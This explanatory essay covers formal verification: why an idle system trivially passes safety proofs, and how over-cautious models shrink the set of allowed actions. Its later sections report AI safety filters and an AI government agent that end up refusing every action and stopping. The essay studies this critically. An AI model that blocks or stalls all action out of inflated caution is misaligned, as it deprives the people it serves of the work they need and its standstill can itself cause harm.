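# Why doing nothing is easy to prove safe, and why stopping can still cause harm

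## Why does a system that does nothing pass a safety proof?

Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine behaves as it should. A proof covers every case that the mathematics describes, including those that nobody thought to test. The method began with small computer programs in the 1960s, and engineers have since applied it to processors, railway signalling, robots and self-driving cars.

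Many safety proofs show that something bad never happens, for example that two trains never enter the same stretch of track, or that a robot arm never hits the person beside it. A system that never acts passes most of these proofs because it never does anything a rule could forbid. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is doing nothing, and other drivers can still die by running into it. A road junction shows both why the proof is so easy and where it can go wrong.

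### A junction with two lights

Two one-way roads cross, and each has a light that shows either red or green. The standard textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) uses a junction like this as a running example.

The *specification* states precisely which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Here it is a single rule, that the two lights are never green together. In teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, the rule is ¬ewG ∨ ¬nsG, which means that the east–west light is not green or the north–south light is not green. The slides follow this with a question for students, "Is this enough?"

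A *run* is one complete sequence of states the system goes through. The state of this junction is a pair of colours, so one run is (red, green), (green, red), (red, green) and so on without end. Runs are infinite by convention, even for a system that stops. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a halt by repeating the final state for ever.

A *world model* is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that a proof is about. For the junction, it lists the possible states, the starting state, and the steps from one state to the next. Proving the junction correct means showing that the specification accepts every run of the model.

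Both of the following controllers satisfy the rule. One starts with (red, green) and swaps both colours at every step, so it reaches only two of the four possible pairs of colours, and neither is (green, green). The other starts with both lights red and leaves them that way, so it only ever reaches (red, red). The second controller's proof is shorter because it has only one state to inspect. The checking method in Baier and Katoen begins at the starting state, follows every possible step and inspects each state it reaches, so the work grows with the number of states and steps.

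A designer can build such a junction by accident. In another example from Baier and Katoen, each light can turn green only in the same step in which the other turns red. That works if the lights start with opposite colours. If both start red, neither can ever change, because the other is already red and so cannot turn red. Checking the rule about green lights would not reveal this mistake. Brown University's *CS195Y Lecture 23* (2017) lists the same outcome, red and red with one side never getting to go "for all of eternity", among the things to watch out for at a junction.

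### Safety and liveness

The standard terms for this problem come from *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), a paper about programs that run several processes at once. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. For traffic lights, "never both green" is a safety property, and "each road gets a green light again and again" is a liveness property.

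*A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) traces safety and liveness to Robert Floyd, who showed in 1967 how to prove that an ordinary program gives the right answer if it finishes, and that it does finish. Few programs with several processes are meant to finish, so Lamport generalised the two requirements, taking their names from Petri nets, a notation for describing concurrent processes. Floyd's version already had the problem with inaction, because a program that loops for ever never gives a wrong answer and so meets the first requirement.

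*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives a safety requirement and a liveness requirement for a lift. The safety requirement is that the lift arrives at a floor only after somebody has called it there, and the liveness requirement is that it eventually goes to every floor where somebody called it. A lift that never leaves the ground floor meets the safety requirement.

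Lamport's wording is informal, since "bad" and "good" can mean almost anything. Alpern and Schneider defined liveness exactly, and gave a definition of safety close to one Lamport had published the year before. They treat a property as the set of runs that have it, written P here.

P is a safety property if every run that violates P begins with a finite stretch whose continuations all violate P. Baier and Katoen call that stretch a *bad prefix*. At the junction, (red, green), (green, green) is a bad prefix because the lights have already broken the rule, whatever they do next.

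A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to an infinite run that satisfies it. A junction that has shown two red lights for a million steps has not violated "each road gets a green light again and again", because the lights could start alternating at the next step. Only the entire infinite run of reds violates it, so someone watching the junction could never point to the moment when it broke the requirement.

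Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to expect a proof that any formal definition of safety or liveness is the correct one. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) mentions another way to formalise "something good eventually happens", the *guarantee property*, which a finite part of a run can establish whatever happens afterwards. "The north road gets a green light at least once" is a guarantee property, but "the north road gets a green light again and again" is not, because no finite number of green lights can establish it. The dead junction satisfies neither property because the north road never gets a green light.

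The main result about the two kinds of property is the *decomposition theorem*: every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved it with topology. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) gives a shorter argument.

Any property P is the conjunction of two properties, S and L. S contains every run whose finite openings each begin some run in P. It is a safety property because a run outside S has some opening that no run in P shares, so every other run with that opening is also outside S. L contains the runs in P and all the runs outside S. Every run in P belongs to both S and L, and any run that belongs to both must be in P.

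It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence of states has a continuation in L. If some run in P begins with the sequence, that run is in L. Otherwise, every continuation of the sequence lies outside S and is therefore in L.

Suppose the full requirement for the junction is that the lights are never green together and that each road gets a green again and again. Then S is the rule that the lights are never green together. The dead junction belongs to S but not to L, so it violates only the liveness half of the requirement.

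Alpern and Schneider (1987) explain in *Recognizing safety and liveness* that safety and liveness also call for different methods of proof. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and shows that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one uses a well-foundedness argument, typically by finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, so the good event must eventually happen. A system that never moves has no steps to check for safety, but it also has no shrinking quantity with which to prove liveness.

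### The proof

Some safety rules concern single states, such as "never both green". A system that does nothing obeys such a rule if its starting state does, because its state never changes. Other safety rules concern the order of events, such as "the lift may arrive only after a call", and showing that doing nothing obeys those takes a short proof.

Write s₀ for the starting state, so that the run of the idle system is s₀ s₀ s₀ … without end. Let P be a safety property, and suppose three things:

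1. Some run in P begins with s₀.
2. When the system does nothing, the state really does stay at s₀.
3. Repeating a state finitely many times never takes a run out of P.

Suppose the idle run is not in P. Since P is a safety property, the idle run then has a bad prefix, which is s₀ repeated n times for some n. By the first supposition, there is a good run s₀ t₁ t₂ …. By the third, the run that has s₀ n times and then continues with t₁ t₂ … is also good. But this run begins with the bad prefix, which no good run can do. So the idle run is in P.

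The same reasoning covers a system that works for a while and then halts. If its history so far still has some good continuation, and the last two suppositions hold, then staying in its present state forever is also a good continuation. This is why an emergency stop looks attractive to anyone who has to prove a system safe.

Lampson (2021) writes in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." Here, code satisfies a spec, or specification, if the spec allows every behaviour of the code that a user could see. Removing behaviours from a system therefore cannot make it violate a specification that it satisfied before. Baier and Katoen give an example in which two processes compete for a resource that only one may use at a time. If a designer deletes the step that lets the second process in while both are waiting, the proof that they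 never use the resource together still holds without further work, although the first process now always has priority.

Programmers run into the idle run in practice. TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems and checking them by computer, always lets a system take a step in which nothing changes. *Temporal Properties*, in the tutorial Learn TLA+, describes a program that switches two servers on and off and always keeps at least one online. It then adds a requirement that looks certain to hold, that the two servers do not both stay online for ever. The checker reports a violation in which the program crashes at the start and both servers stay on. That crash does not break the rule about keeping one server online, because it leaves both on. For the new requirement to pass, the tutorial has to add an assumption that the program does not stop for ever when it could go on.

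### Three conditions

The three suppositions in the proof are easy to overlook in Lampson's one-line version, and a physical system can fail any of them.

A system that does nothing passes a safety proof only if its starting state is acceptable. If both lights are green when the power comes on, a controller that does nothing leaves the junction unsafe. A starting state can also fail in a less visible way. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock (being stuck) as a safety property. The badly designed junction whose lights both start red is stuck from the first moment, so a specification that included this property would reject it.

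An idle system passes a safety proof only if the world does not become unsafe while the system is idle. In a model whose states consist only of two colours, nothing changes unless the controller acts. The University of Edinburgh slides include a richer model of a single light, where cars arrive at any time and leave only when the light is green. If that light stays red, the queue keeps growing. A rule that no more than twenty cars may wait would then be a safety property that inaction violates when the twenty-first car arrives. The slides also raise the question of whether to model drivers who break the rules. Such drivers cannot affect the property "never both green", but they can violate "no two cars collide in the junction", because a controller that shows red to everyone cannot stop someone from driving through.

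A system that does nothing passes only if the safety rule does not require anything to change and, above all, contains no deadline. Baier and Katoen discuss a traffic light in which every red must come immediately after a yellow. Their formula applies to each state separately, so yellow, yellow, red, red is a bad prefix because the last red follows another red. A light that stays red therefore breaks this safety rule almost at once.

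Alpern and Schneider mention an even purer case, the requirement that a variable x have a different value in any two successive states. They count it as a safety property. Lamport's definition excludes it because he assumed that repeating a state never affects whether a property holds, which is the third supposition. That supposition is therefore built into his definition, but Lampson's line has exceptions if we use Alpern and Schneider's.

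### Deadlines

As a first approximation, safety requirements are about harm and liveness requirements are about usefulness, but this distinction doesn't hold when requirements include time limits.

Suppose a designer requires that no light at the junction stays red for more than 90 seconds in a row, and the model takes one step per second. The dead junction obeys this rule for 90 states and breaks it at the 91st. The violation happens at a specific step and nothing afterwards can undo it, so the rule is a safety property by the formal definition. Lampson likewise classes the requirement that a computer deliver a result within two seconds as a safety property, "violated after two seconds". In the lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties*, Katoen (2007) lists "the program terminates within 31 computational steps" among examples of liveness properties, but then points out that a finite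 run can violate it.

Lampson says both that doing nothing satisfies every safety specification and that a two-second limit is a safety specification. He reconciles the two claims with a clock. If a specification includes real time, the model contains a clock that ticks, so "the code always does something". The second supposition of the proof above then fails, because the state no longer stays at s₀ when the program is idle. If the model has no clock and the limit is counted in steps, the third supposition fails instead. In both cases, a program that does nothing violates the deadline.

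Lampson thinks time limits are usually what matters, because "eventually" is of little use to somebody who is waiting. Lamport goes further in a passage that Katoen reproduces, calling it meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, since one would have to watch it forever. He regards liveness as an approximation to what people actually want, such as a program that ends within a hundred years. The approximation is convenient because proving a time limit requires assumptions about how long every step takes, whereas proving that the program eventually ends requires none of these and still rules out an infinite loop.

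A designer who wants to rule out a dead junction, or a robot that never leaves its charging station, can add a liveness property or a deadline. A deadline is harder to prove, but someone can observe when the system misses it.

### Models that allow too much

A proof about a model applies to a real junction only if the model and the junction are related in the right way. The standard way to ensure this is *over-approximation*, where the model allows everything that can really happen and usually more. In the Edinburgh light model, for example, cars may arrive at any time in any pattern, including patterns that no real road has ever produced.

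Baier and Katoen prove that if every finite stretch of behaviour in the real system also occurs in the model, then every safety property of the model holds for the real system. If the real system could produce a finite stretch that violates a safety property (a bad prefix), the model could produce it too, and the model's safety proof has already ruled that out.

For a liveness property to carry over from a model to a program, the model has to include the program's infinite runs as well as its finite ones. Baier and Katoen give the example of a program stuck in an infinite loop and a model that picks some whole number k, takes k steps and then reaches its goal. Any finite stretch of the program's looping also occurs in the model when k is large enough, yet the model always reaches its goal eventually and the program never does.

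An over-approximate model includes events that never happen in reality, so an action that is harmless on the actual road can fail the proof because of one of them. But if the model leaves out something real, such as a driver who ignores a red light, the theorem guarantees nothing about the actual road, whether the controller acts or does nothing.

For engineers who build physical machines, a *safe state* is an operating condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable, and a *fail-safe* machine is designed to go to a safe state after a fault, often by coming to a standstill. Many traffic signals, for instance, switch to flashing lights when a monitor detects two conflicting greens. Whether a standstill is a safe state depends on where the machine stands and what the people around it do next, so we can judge this from the sequence s₀ s₀ s₀ … only if the model includes both.

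## How does caution shrink the set of provably safe actions until only inaction is left?

The more an over-approximate model allows, the more harmless actions fail the safety proof.

Suppose a machine picks one action at a time. For each action a, its model gives R(a), the set of outcomes that could follow. The specification defines G, the set of acceptable outcomes. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Here it allows action a only if every outcome in R(a) is in G.

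Suppose the designer is unsure how fast people nearby might move, and enlarges the model to cover faster movement. Each R(a) then stays the same or grows. Actions the filter already blocked stay blocked, because their unacceptable outcomes are still possible. Some actions it used to allow may now have an unacceptable outcome, so it blocks those too. Accounting for any further uncertainty has the same effect, so the allowed set can shrink but never grow.

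The *null action*, which a model labels as doing nothing, is usually the last action that can still be proved safe. Many models assume that it changes nothing, and some specifications accept any outcome it leads to. In either case, widening the model to cover more possibilities cannot rule it out.

### How far away must people be before a robot may move?

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) proves safety rules for wheeled robots that share space with moving obstacles such as pedestrians. One goal was *passive safety*, which guarantees that the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens. By that definition a stopped robot is always safe, even if it has stopped where nobody can avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues note this weakness.

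The robot makes decisions at short intervals. It may always brake as hard as it can, and once it has stopped it may always stay where it is. It may accelerate onto a new path only if the distance d to the nearest person satisfies

d > s²/2b + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

where

- s is the robot's current speed,
- b is the deceleration that its brakes can deliver,
- A is its maximum acceleration,
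- ε is the longest time that can pass before its next decision, including delays in sensing and computing,
- V is the highest speed at which anyone might move.

The formula describes the worst case on a straight line. The robot starts to accelerate just as a person heads straight for it. For ε seconds the robot cannot revise its decision, so it covers sε + Aε²/2 metres and reaches a speed of s + Aε. Then it brakes for (s + Aε)/b seconds and covers another (s + Aε)²/2b metres. The person approaches at speed V the whole time. Adding the robot's two distances to the person's gives the right-hand side. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the same margin is enough on curved paths.

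With A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, a stopped robot may start only when the nearest person is more than 1.75 m away if people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, or more than 8.25 m away if anyone might run at 8 m/s. For a robot already moving at 1 m/s, these distances are 4.75 m and 17.75 m.

Mitsch and colleagues also derived versions of the rule for a robot that does not know exactly where it is, how fast it is going or how well its brakes will grip. The table adds each uncertainty separately to the case of people walking, using illustrative sizes.

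| What the designer allows for | Distance needed at rest | Distance needed at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| People walking at up to 1.5 m/s | 1.75 m | 4.75 m |
| The same, with the robot's position off by up to 0.25 m | 2.00 m | 5.00 m |
| The same, with the speed reading off by up to 0.2 m/s | 2.27 m | 5.47 m |
| The same, with brakes that may deliver only half their power | 2.63 m | 8.13 m |
| People running at up to 8 m/s, and no other uncertainty | 8.25 m | 17.75 m |

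A crowd has to leave these distances free around the robot. To keep the proof's arithmetic simple, Mitsch and colleagues measure d along two perpendicular axes and take the larger gap, so the empty zone must be a square around the robot. For a stopped robot, the square covers about 12 m² when people walk and about 272 m² when they might run. If people stood at random in a hall with one person for every 10 m², the smaller square would be empty about 29% of the time and the larger one practically never. With one person for every 2 m², even the smaller square would be empty only about 0.2% of the time.

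So the designer has to choose V. With V = 1.5 m/s the robot can move, but the proof does not cover a running child. Raising V to 8 m/s covers the child, but the robot then stands still in most public places. Mitsch and colleagues suggest adjusting the bounds to what the robot knows at the time, for instance when only slow obstacles are around, though the proof then depends on that knowledge being right.

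Some of the caution comes from the basic controller's limited choices rather than from uncertainty. The controller can only accelerate fully or brake fully, so its rule assumes full acceleration every time. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a finer rule that checks the acceleration the robot proposes. For a robot moving at 1 m/s among walkers, with the same A, b and ε, this rule permits any acceleration when the nearest person is more than 4.75 m away. At 4 m it permits only about half the maximum. Just beyond 3.25 m the robot can at most hold its speed, and at 2 m it must brake fully. If people might run at 8 m/s, the same robot would have to brake at about two-thirds of full power with the nearest person 10 m away.

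They removed another source of caution by limiting what the robot is responsible for. Under the basic rule, a person close behind the robot forces it to stop, even when driving on would increase the distance between them. In their version for roads with lanes, the robot is responsible only for avoiding obstacles it can see, and others must avoid hitting it from behind. This gives the robot more freedom, but the proof covers fewer collisions.

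### The freezing robot problem

Many robots plan with predictions of where people will probably go, rather than with worst-case bounds, and they have a similar problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every available movement unsafe and stops the robot. Some robots make needless detours instead.

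Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, identifies one cause as planners predicting each person's path separately. Uncertainty about each person's position increases the further ahead the planner looks. On a map, each prediction is an ellipse that grows until it overlaps its neighbours, leaving no gap for the robot. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

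Better prediction solves this problem in a sparse crowd, but Trautman argues that it cannot work in general. Suppose the robot knew exactly where each person would walk. If several people came towards it shoulder to shoulder, every path straight ahead would still hit somebody. A human pedestrian would keep walking, because the others would move over a little.

The robot's model includes wild movements that people never make and leaves out an ordinary one, stepping aside for a robot. Better data about how people walk when no robot is there would correct only the first mistake.

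Trautman's answer was to predict everybody's path together, including the robot's. His method takes a probability distribution over each person's possible paths and multiplies these distributions together with a factor that makes any combination unlikely if two paths come close at the same moment. The planner looks for the most probable combination, the robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, and the calculation starts again. People give way slightly in the probable combinations, so the robot finds a gap.

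Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between food and drink stations. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Over about three months, they attempted around 800 runs and completed 488.

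The experiment compared two versions of the joint prediction method with a planner that predicted people separately, a simple reactive planner, and human operators using a remote control. A run counted as unsafe, and an operator stopped it, if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

The reactive planner is the clearest case of the set of allowed actions shrinking to nothing. Like the controller of Mitsch and colleagues, it builds on the dynamic window algorithm, a standard method for choosing a robot's speed and direction. Ten times a second it considered a few forward speeds between 0 and 0.3 m/s, discarded those with too high a chance of collision and took the fastest one left. It was never unsafe, but when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward until enough people had left.

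The planner that predicted each person's movement separately could move the robot in any direction, and it was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. It had trouble finding safe paths through the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. A model that ignores cooperation can therefore make a robot more dangerous as well as slower if the planner keeps looking for a way around.

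The basic joint method was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. A version that also predicted where diners were heading was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, and in most crowds it was nearly as quick as the human operators. Trautman and colleagues conclude that robots need a model of cooperation to cross dense crowds safely and efficiently.

The overall percentages overstate the joint methods' advantage, because their runs happened to fall in thinner crowds. Trautman and colleagues also give the counts for each band of crowd density. Suppose each joint method had kept its own rate of unsafe runs in each band but faced the same mix of crowds as the planner that predicted people separately. The better joint method would then have been unsafe about 32% of the time and the basic one about 42%, compared with 63% for the separate planner. That is still a large advantage, but it is a factor of two at best, while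 the paper reports more than three. An operator also walked within a few metres of the robot on every run, which the researchers say probably influenced the crowd.

A joint prediction is also weaker than a safety proof. The filter described above requires every possible outcome to be acceptable, but the joint planner acts on the most probable one. If a diner does not step aside, the method does not guarantee that the robot will have stopped by the time they meet.

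Later work has tried other ways to avoid freezing. *Frozone* (2020) does not assume that people will cooperate. It predicts which pedestrians are likely to box the robot in and steers away from that area early, to make freezing rarer at densities of up to one person per square metre. *L2B* (2020) lets the robot address the people around it so that they clear a path, which changes their behaviour rather than the planner's assumptions about it.

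*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that researchers have defined the problem too narrowly by looking only for complete stops. An autonomous car that creeps across a junction has a milder form of the same problem. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, below the density at which the cafeteria robot stopped altogether.

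### When a system learns its model from data

A designer sets a bound such as V by hand. A system that learns about the world from data has a different kind of uncertainty, because several theories may fit the data but predict harm from different actions.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety filter that rejects an action if its probability of harm exceeds a threshold C under any plausible theory. The filter ranks theories from highest to lowest *posterior* probability, which combines how probable a theory was beforehand with how well it fits the data. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it, where the designer sets α between 0 and 1.

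Suppose a delivery robot can cross a hall by the left, middle or right aisle, and C is 5%. The robot has four theories about the hall.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the running total | Harm on the left | Harm in the middle | Harm on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 60% | 1.00 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Children are playing on the left | 25% | 0.29 | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| The middle aisle is wet | 10% | 0.11 | 1% | 30% | 2% |
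| A door on the right is about to open | 5% | 0.05 | 2% | 1% | 40% |

With α = 0.5 only the first theory counts as plausible, and the filter allows all three aisles. Lowering α to 0.2 adds the theory about the children and removes the left aisle. At α = 0.1 the theory about the wet floor counts too, so only the right aisle remains. At α = 0.04 all four theories count and the filter rejects every aisle, though the hall itself hasn't changed. If the filter instead averaged the harm over all four theories, weighted by their posteriors, the middle aisle would average 4.2% and the right one 3.7%, and both would pass.

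Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains among the plausible ones. When it does, the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories is never below the true probability of harm. But a system that considers many theories can give each only a little prior probability, so α has to be tiny for this guarantee to hold.

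In their experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, each with an unknown average reward, for up to 25 rounds. Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a limit, which makes the game "explode" and end. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so it would need an α below about 0.00005 to be 95% sure of the guarantee.

With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, the filter rejected few actions, and the agent exploded often because the filter usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous options. At intermediate values of α, the filter did about as well as one that averages over the theories.

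Raising C doesn't easily solve this either, because small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, an agent has a 93% chance of causing one within 25 rounds.

More data can help by lowering the posterior of wrong theories, which can let the allowed set grow again. For independent samples from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior eventually settles on the true theory. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions does not have such samples, and it learns nothing from actions it never tries. A filter that blocks everything therefore keeps the agent from gathering evidence that might have discredited the alarming theory. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Harmless actions might count as harmful under some simple theories however much data there is, and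 they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

If the filter rejects all ten options, the episode ends. Nothing can explode after that, so stopping is harmless by construction. The paper's definition of harm could cover the consequences of stopping, but in the experiment the only consequence is lost reward.

### A government that refuses to act

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, prove a similar result for an AI system that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. They model society as moving between states depending on the system's actions. People rate how satisfied they would be in each state, and total welfare is the sum of their satisfaction over time, discounted by a factor γ < 1 at each step.

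An action is safe, in their sense, if the best possible policy could still be expected to achieve a total welfare of at least ω afterwards. They take any decision-making system, however opaque, and remove the actions that they cannot show to be safe. An action stays only if its estimated value is at least

γω + U_max + m

U_max, the highest possible satisfaction, appears because an action's value includes the satisfaction that follows immediately, and high satisfaction at the next step should not hide a ruined future. The margin m covers errors in the estimate. Some of those errors shrink as the system simulates more futures and asks more people, but one part of the margin depends only on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. That part is 2ΔU·d′/(1 − γ)², where ΔU is the range of the satisfaction scale and d′ measures the model's largest error anywhere.

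The formula is very demanding. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, welfare is the average over everyone, and γ = 0.9, so no action can have a value above 10. If ω is 5, half the maximum, the threshold is 5.5 + 200d′ even with unlimited simulation and a poll of the whole population. No action can pass once d′ exceeds 0.0225, which happens if the model gives a 52.3% chance to some event whose true chance is 50%.

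Much of this strictness comes from the proof, not from any danger. If ω is 0, every action is safe by definition, yet the method still rejects all of them once the model assigns that same event a probability of about 54.5%. Berdoz and Wattenhofer did not run an experiment, but in a remark after the theorem they conclude more generally that an inaccurate model drastically reduces the number of actions the method can verify, and that at some point the safe policy "will refuse to take any action".

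When no action passes, the policy stops operating. Berdoz and Wattenhofer add that society is then, with high probability, not in a destructive state, meaning one from which even the best policy could not reach ω. So the best policy could probably still reach ω, but a government that has stopped making decisions is not following that policy.

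## When does the proof that inaction is safe break down?

In the proof about the idle run, the state stayed at s₀ forever. The state of a physical system usually includes things that keep moving while the machine does nothing, such as traffic, the wind or the machine itself. Control engineers describe such a system with the equation

x′ = f(x, u, w)

where

- x is the state, and x′ is the rate at which it changes,
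- u is the input that the machine chooses,
- w is the *disturbance*, which covers everything the machine does not choose, from a gust of wind to another driver's decision.

The null action is one input, u₀. Let G now be the set of acceptable states. Doing nothing is safe from every acceptable state only if G is *invariant* under u₀, meaning that a state that starts in G stays there for as long as the machine applies u₀, under every disturbance the model allows. If G is not invariant, inaction is safe only from states in the largest invariant subset of G, which may be empty.

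Inaction is safe for a robot parked in a locked, empty room with its motors off if its only rule is not to touch the walls. Nothing in the model changes, so G is invariant. The proof breaks down for an aircraft that has its engines off, sinks at 8 m/s and must stay above 300 m. From 10,000 m, it breaks the rule after about 20 minutes. A higher start only delays this, so inaction is not permanently safe from any state.

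Aircraft stay up because a pilot or autopilot keeps acting. To prove that this works, engineers look for a *controlled invariant set*, a set of states that the aircraft can always be kept inside with the right inputs, whatever disturbances occur.

A car heading for a wall shows how these sets differ. It is moving at v m/s, is d metres from the wall and cannot steer around it, and the only unacceptable state is contact. Ignoring friction, doing nothing is safe only if the car is standing still. If the car can brake at b m/s², it is safe if d is greater than v²/(2b), which is 33 m when v is 20 and b is 6. Mitsch and colleagues use the same condition as the invariant in their proof for robots among stationary obstacles.

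At 25 m from the wall the car has not touched anything, so its state is still in G. But even if it brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at 10 m/s. Roboticists call this an *inevitable collision state*, meaning that every available input eventually leads to a collision. To prevent collisions, a controller has to keep the car out of these states as well.

### Too close to stop, too far to go

At a yellow light, a driver may find that neither stopping nor going on is acceptable. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) analysed this in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* and called the stretch of road where it happens a *dilemma zone*.

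Suppose a car approaches a junction at 20 m/s. The driver takes 1 second to react and can brake comfortably at 3 m/s². The yellow light lasts 4 seconds, and the car has to travel 20 m past the stop line to clear the junction.

- To stop, the driver needs 20 m for the reaction and 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 67 m for the braking, so about 87 m.
- To clear the junction, the car has 4 seconds, in which it covers 80 m. The last 20 m lie beyond the line, so it can be at most 60 m from the line when the light changes.

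A driver between 60 m and 87 m from the line can do neither. *Dilemma Zone Warning System Final Report* (2022), a University of Maryland study, says that drivers caught there often run the red light, and that the accidents are severe because speeds are high.

The dilemma zone depends on how much braking is considered acceptable. If the driver brakes at 5 m/s² instead, the stopping distance is exactly 60 m and the zone disappears, but a driver close behind may not be able to stop as quickly. Unlike an inevitable collision state, the zone does not guarantee a crash, because a car still in the junction when the light turns red gets through unharmed if the crossing traffic waits.

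Once the light has turned yellow, a driver in the zone can't do anything about it, but the engineer who sets the light can. If v is the speed, r the reaction time, b the braking and L the distance needed to clear the junction, the zone vanishes when the yellow lasts at least

r + v/2b + L/v

which is 5.3 seconds here. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996), in *A review of the yellow interval dilemma*, confirm that the 1960 formula can eliminate the dilemma for a given junction if cars approach at the speed limit.

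The dilemma zone can return at other speeds. With a yellow of 5.3 seconds, it runs from about 113 m to 129 m for a driver at 25 m/s. A driver at 5 m/s has a shorter one, from about 7 m to 9 m, because a slow car takes so long to clear the junction.

The 1960 calculation is correct under its assumptions, but it also assumes a constant speed, which leaves out drivers who slow down to turn. Suppose a driver 80 m from the line at 20 m/s is too close to stop and has to slow to 8 m/s for the turn. The car leaves the junction about 7.7 seconds after the light turns yellow, more than 2 seconds into the red. According to SSTI's *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* (2020), the Institute of Transportation Engineers recommended a new method to correct this, based on work by Mats Järlström.

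### Harm that a rule does not count

Mitsch and colleagues write passive safety as

s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0

where s is the robot's speed, p its position and o the position of an obstacle. In words, if the robot is moving, its distance from the obstacle is greater than zero. If the robot is not moving, the formula is true whatever the distance. A robot that never moves therefore has a *vacuous proof*, one that succeeds only because the system never does what the requirement is about.

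The rule blames any collision on whoever was moving. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer illustrate the problem with this in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, using the example of a robot that moves quickly into place right in front of a train and stops.

It makes sense to base the safety rule on blame, because no robot can guarantee that it will never collide. Somebody else can always drive into it. A blame rule requires only what the robot can control, and if everybody follows the passive safety rule, there are no collisions.

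Passive friendly safety requires more. While the robot is moving, it must keep a distance of more than

V²/2b₀ + τV

from each obstacle, where V is the highest speed of the obstacles, b₀ is the braking they can manage and τ is their reaction time. This leaves them room to stop if the robot does. For people walking at 1.5 m/s who can slow down at 2 m/s² after 1 second, it comes to about 2 m. For traffic at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, it is 75 + 45 = 120 m. If drivers take 3 seconds to react, it is 165 m, and if the road is wet and they can only brake at 3 m/s², it is 195 m.

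The stricter rule also restricts where the robot can start. Under passive safety, a stationary robot may start anywhere it isn't already touching something. Under passive friendly safety, the proof requires even a stationary robot to start at the full distance, because otherwise an obstacle could start too close to avoid hitting it. For example, a robot parked 50 m ahead of fast traffic would not meet this requirement.

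For this proof, Mitsch and colleagues had to change their model of the obstacles. Their earlier model let obstacles change speed and direction instantly, which is cautious when the question is whether an obstacle might hit a moving robot. But an obstacle that can stop instantly can always avoid a stationary robot, so the proof would have had little bearing on real vehicles. The new model gives obstacles limited brakes and a reaction time, and does not let them steer around the robot. A more permissive model is therefore not always more cautious, because it can give other people abilities they don't have.

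Passive friendly safety still assigns blame: if an obstacle has room to stop and doesn't, it is at fault and the robot counts as safe. The rule is also hard to satisfy in ordinary traffic, where few vehicles are 120 m apart.

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed another set of blame rules for self-driving cars in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its best-known rule requires a car to keep far enough behind the one in front to stop even if that car brakes hard. With the numbers above, and a follower who does not accelerate while reacting, the required distance to a stationary car is again 120 m. Mobileye's rule makes the approaching driver responsible for keeping that distance, whereas passive friendly safety makes the robot responsible for leaving it. A car that stops in a motorway lane can therefore satisfy Mobileye's rule while the driver who runs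 into it breaks the rule. Another of Mobileye's rules requires a car to avoid an accident that would be somebody else's fault if it can do so without causing another.

Mobileye also has a rule against reckless cutting in, and a single snapshot of the collision is not enough to check it. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer compare a car that cuts in front of another and gets hit with a car that gets hit because the driver behind fell asleep. The two collisions look the same at the moment of impact, so the three researchers suggest that the model has to record what led up to the collision.

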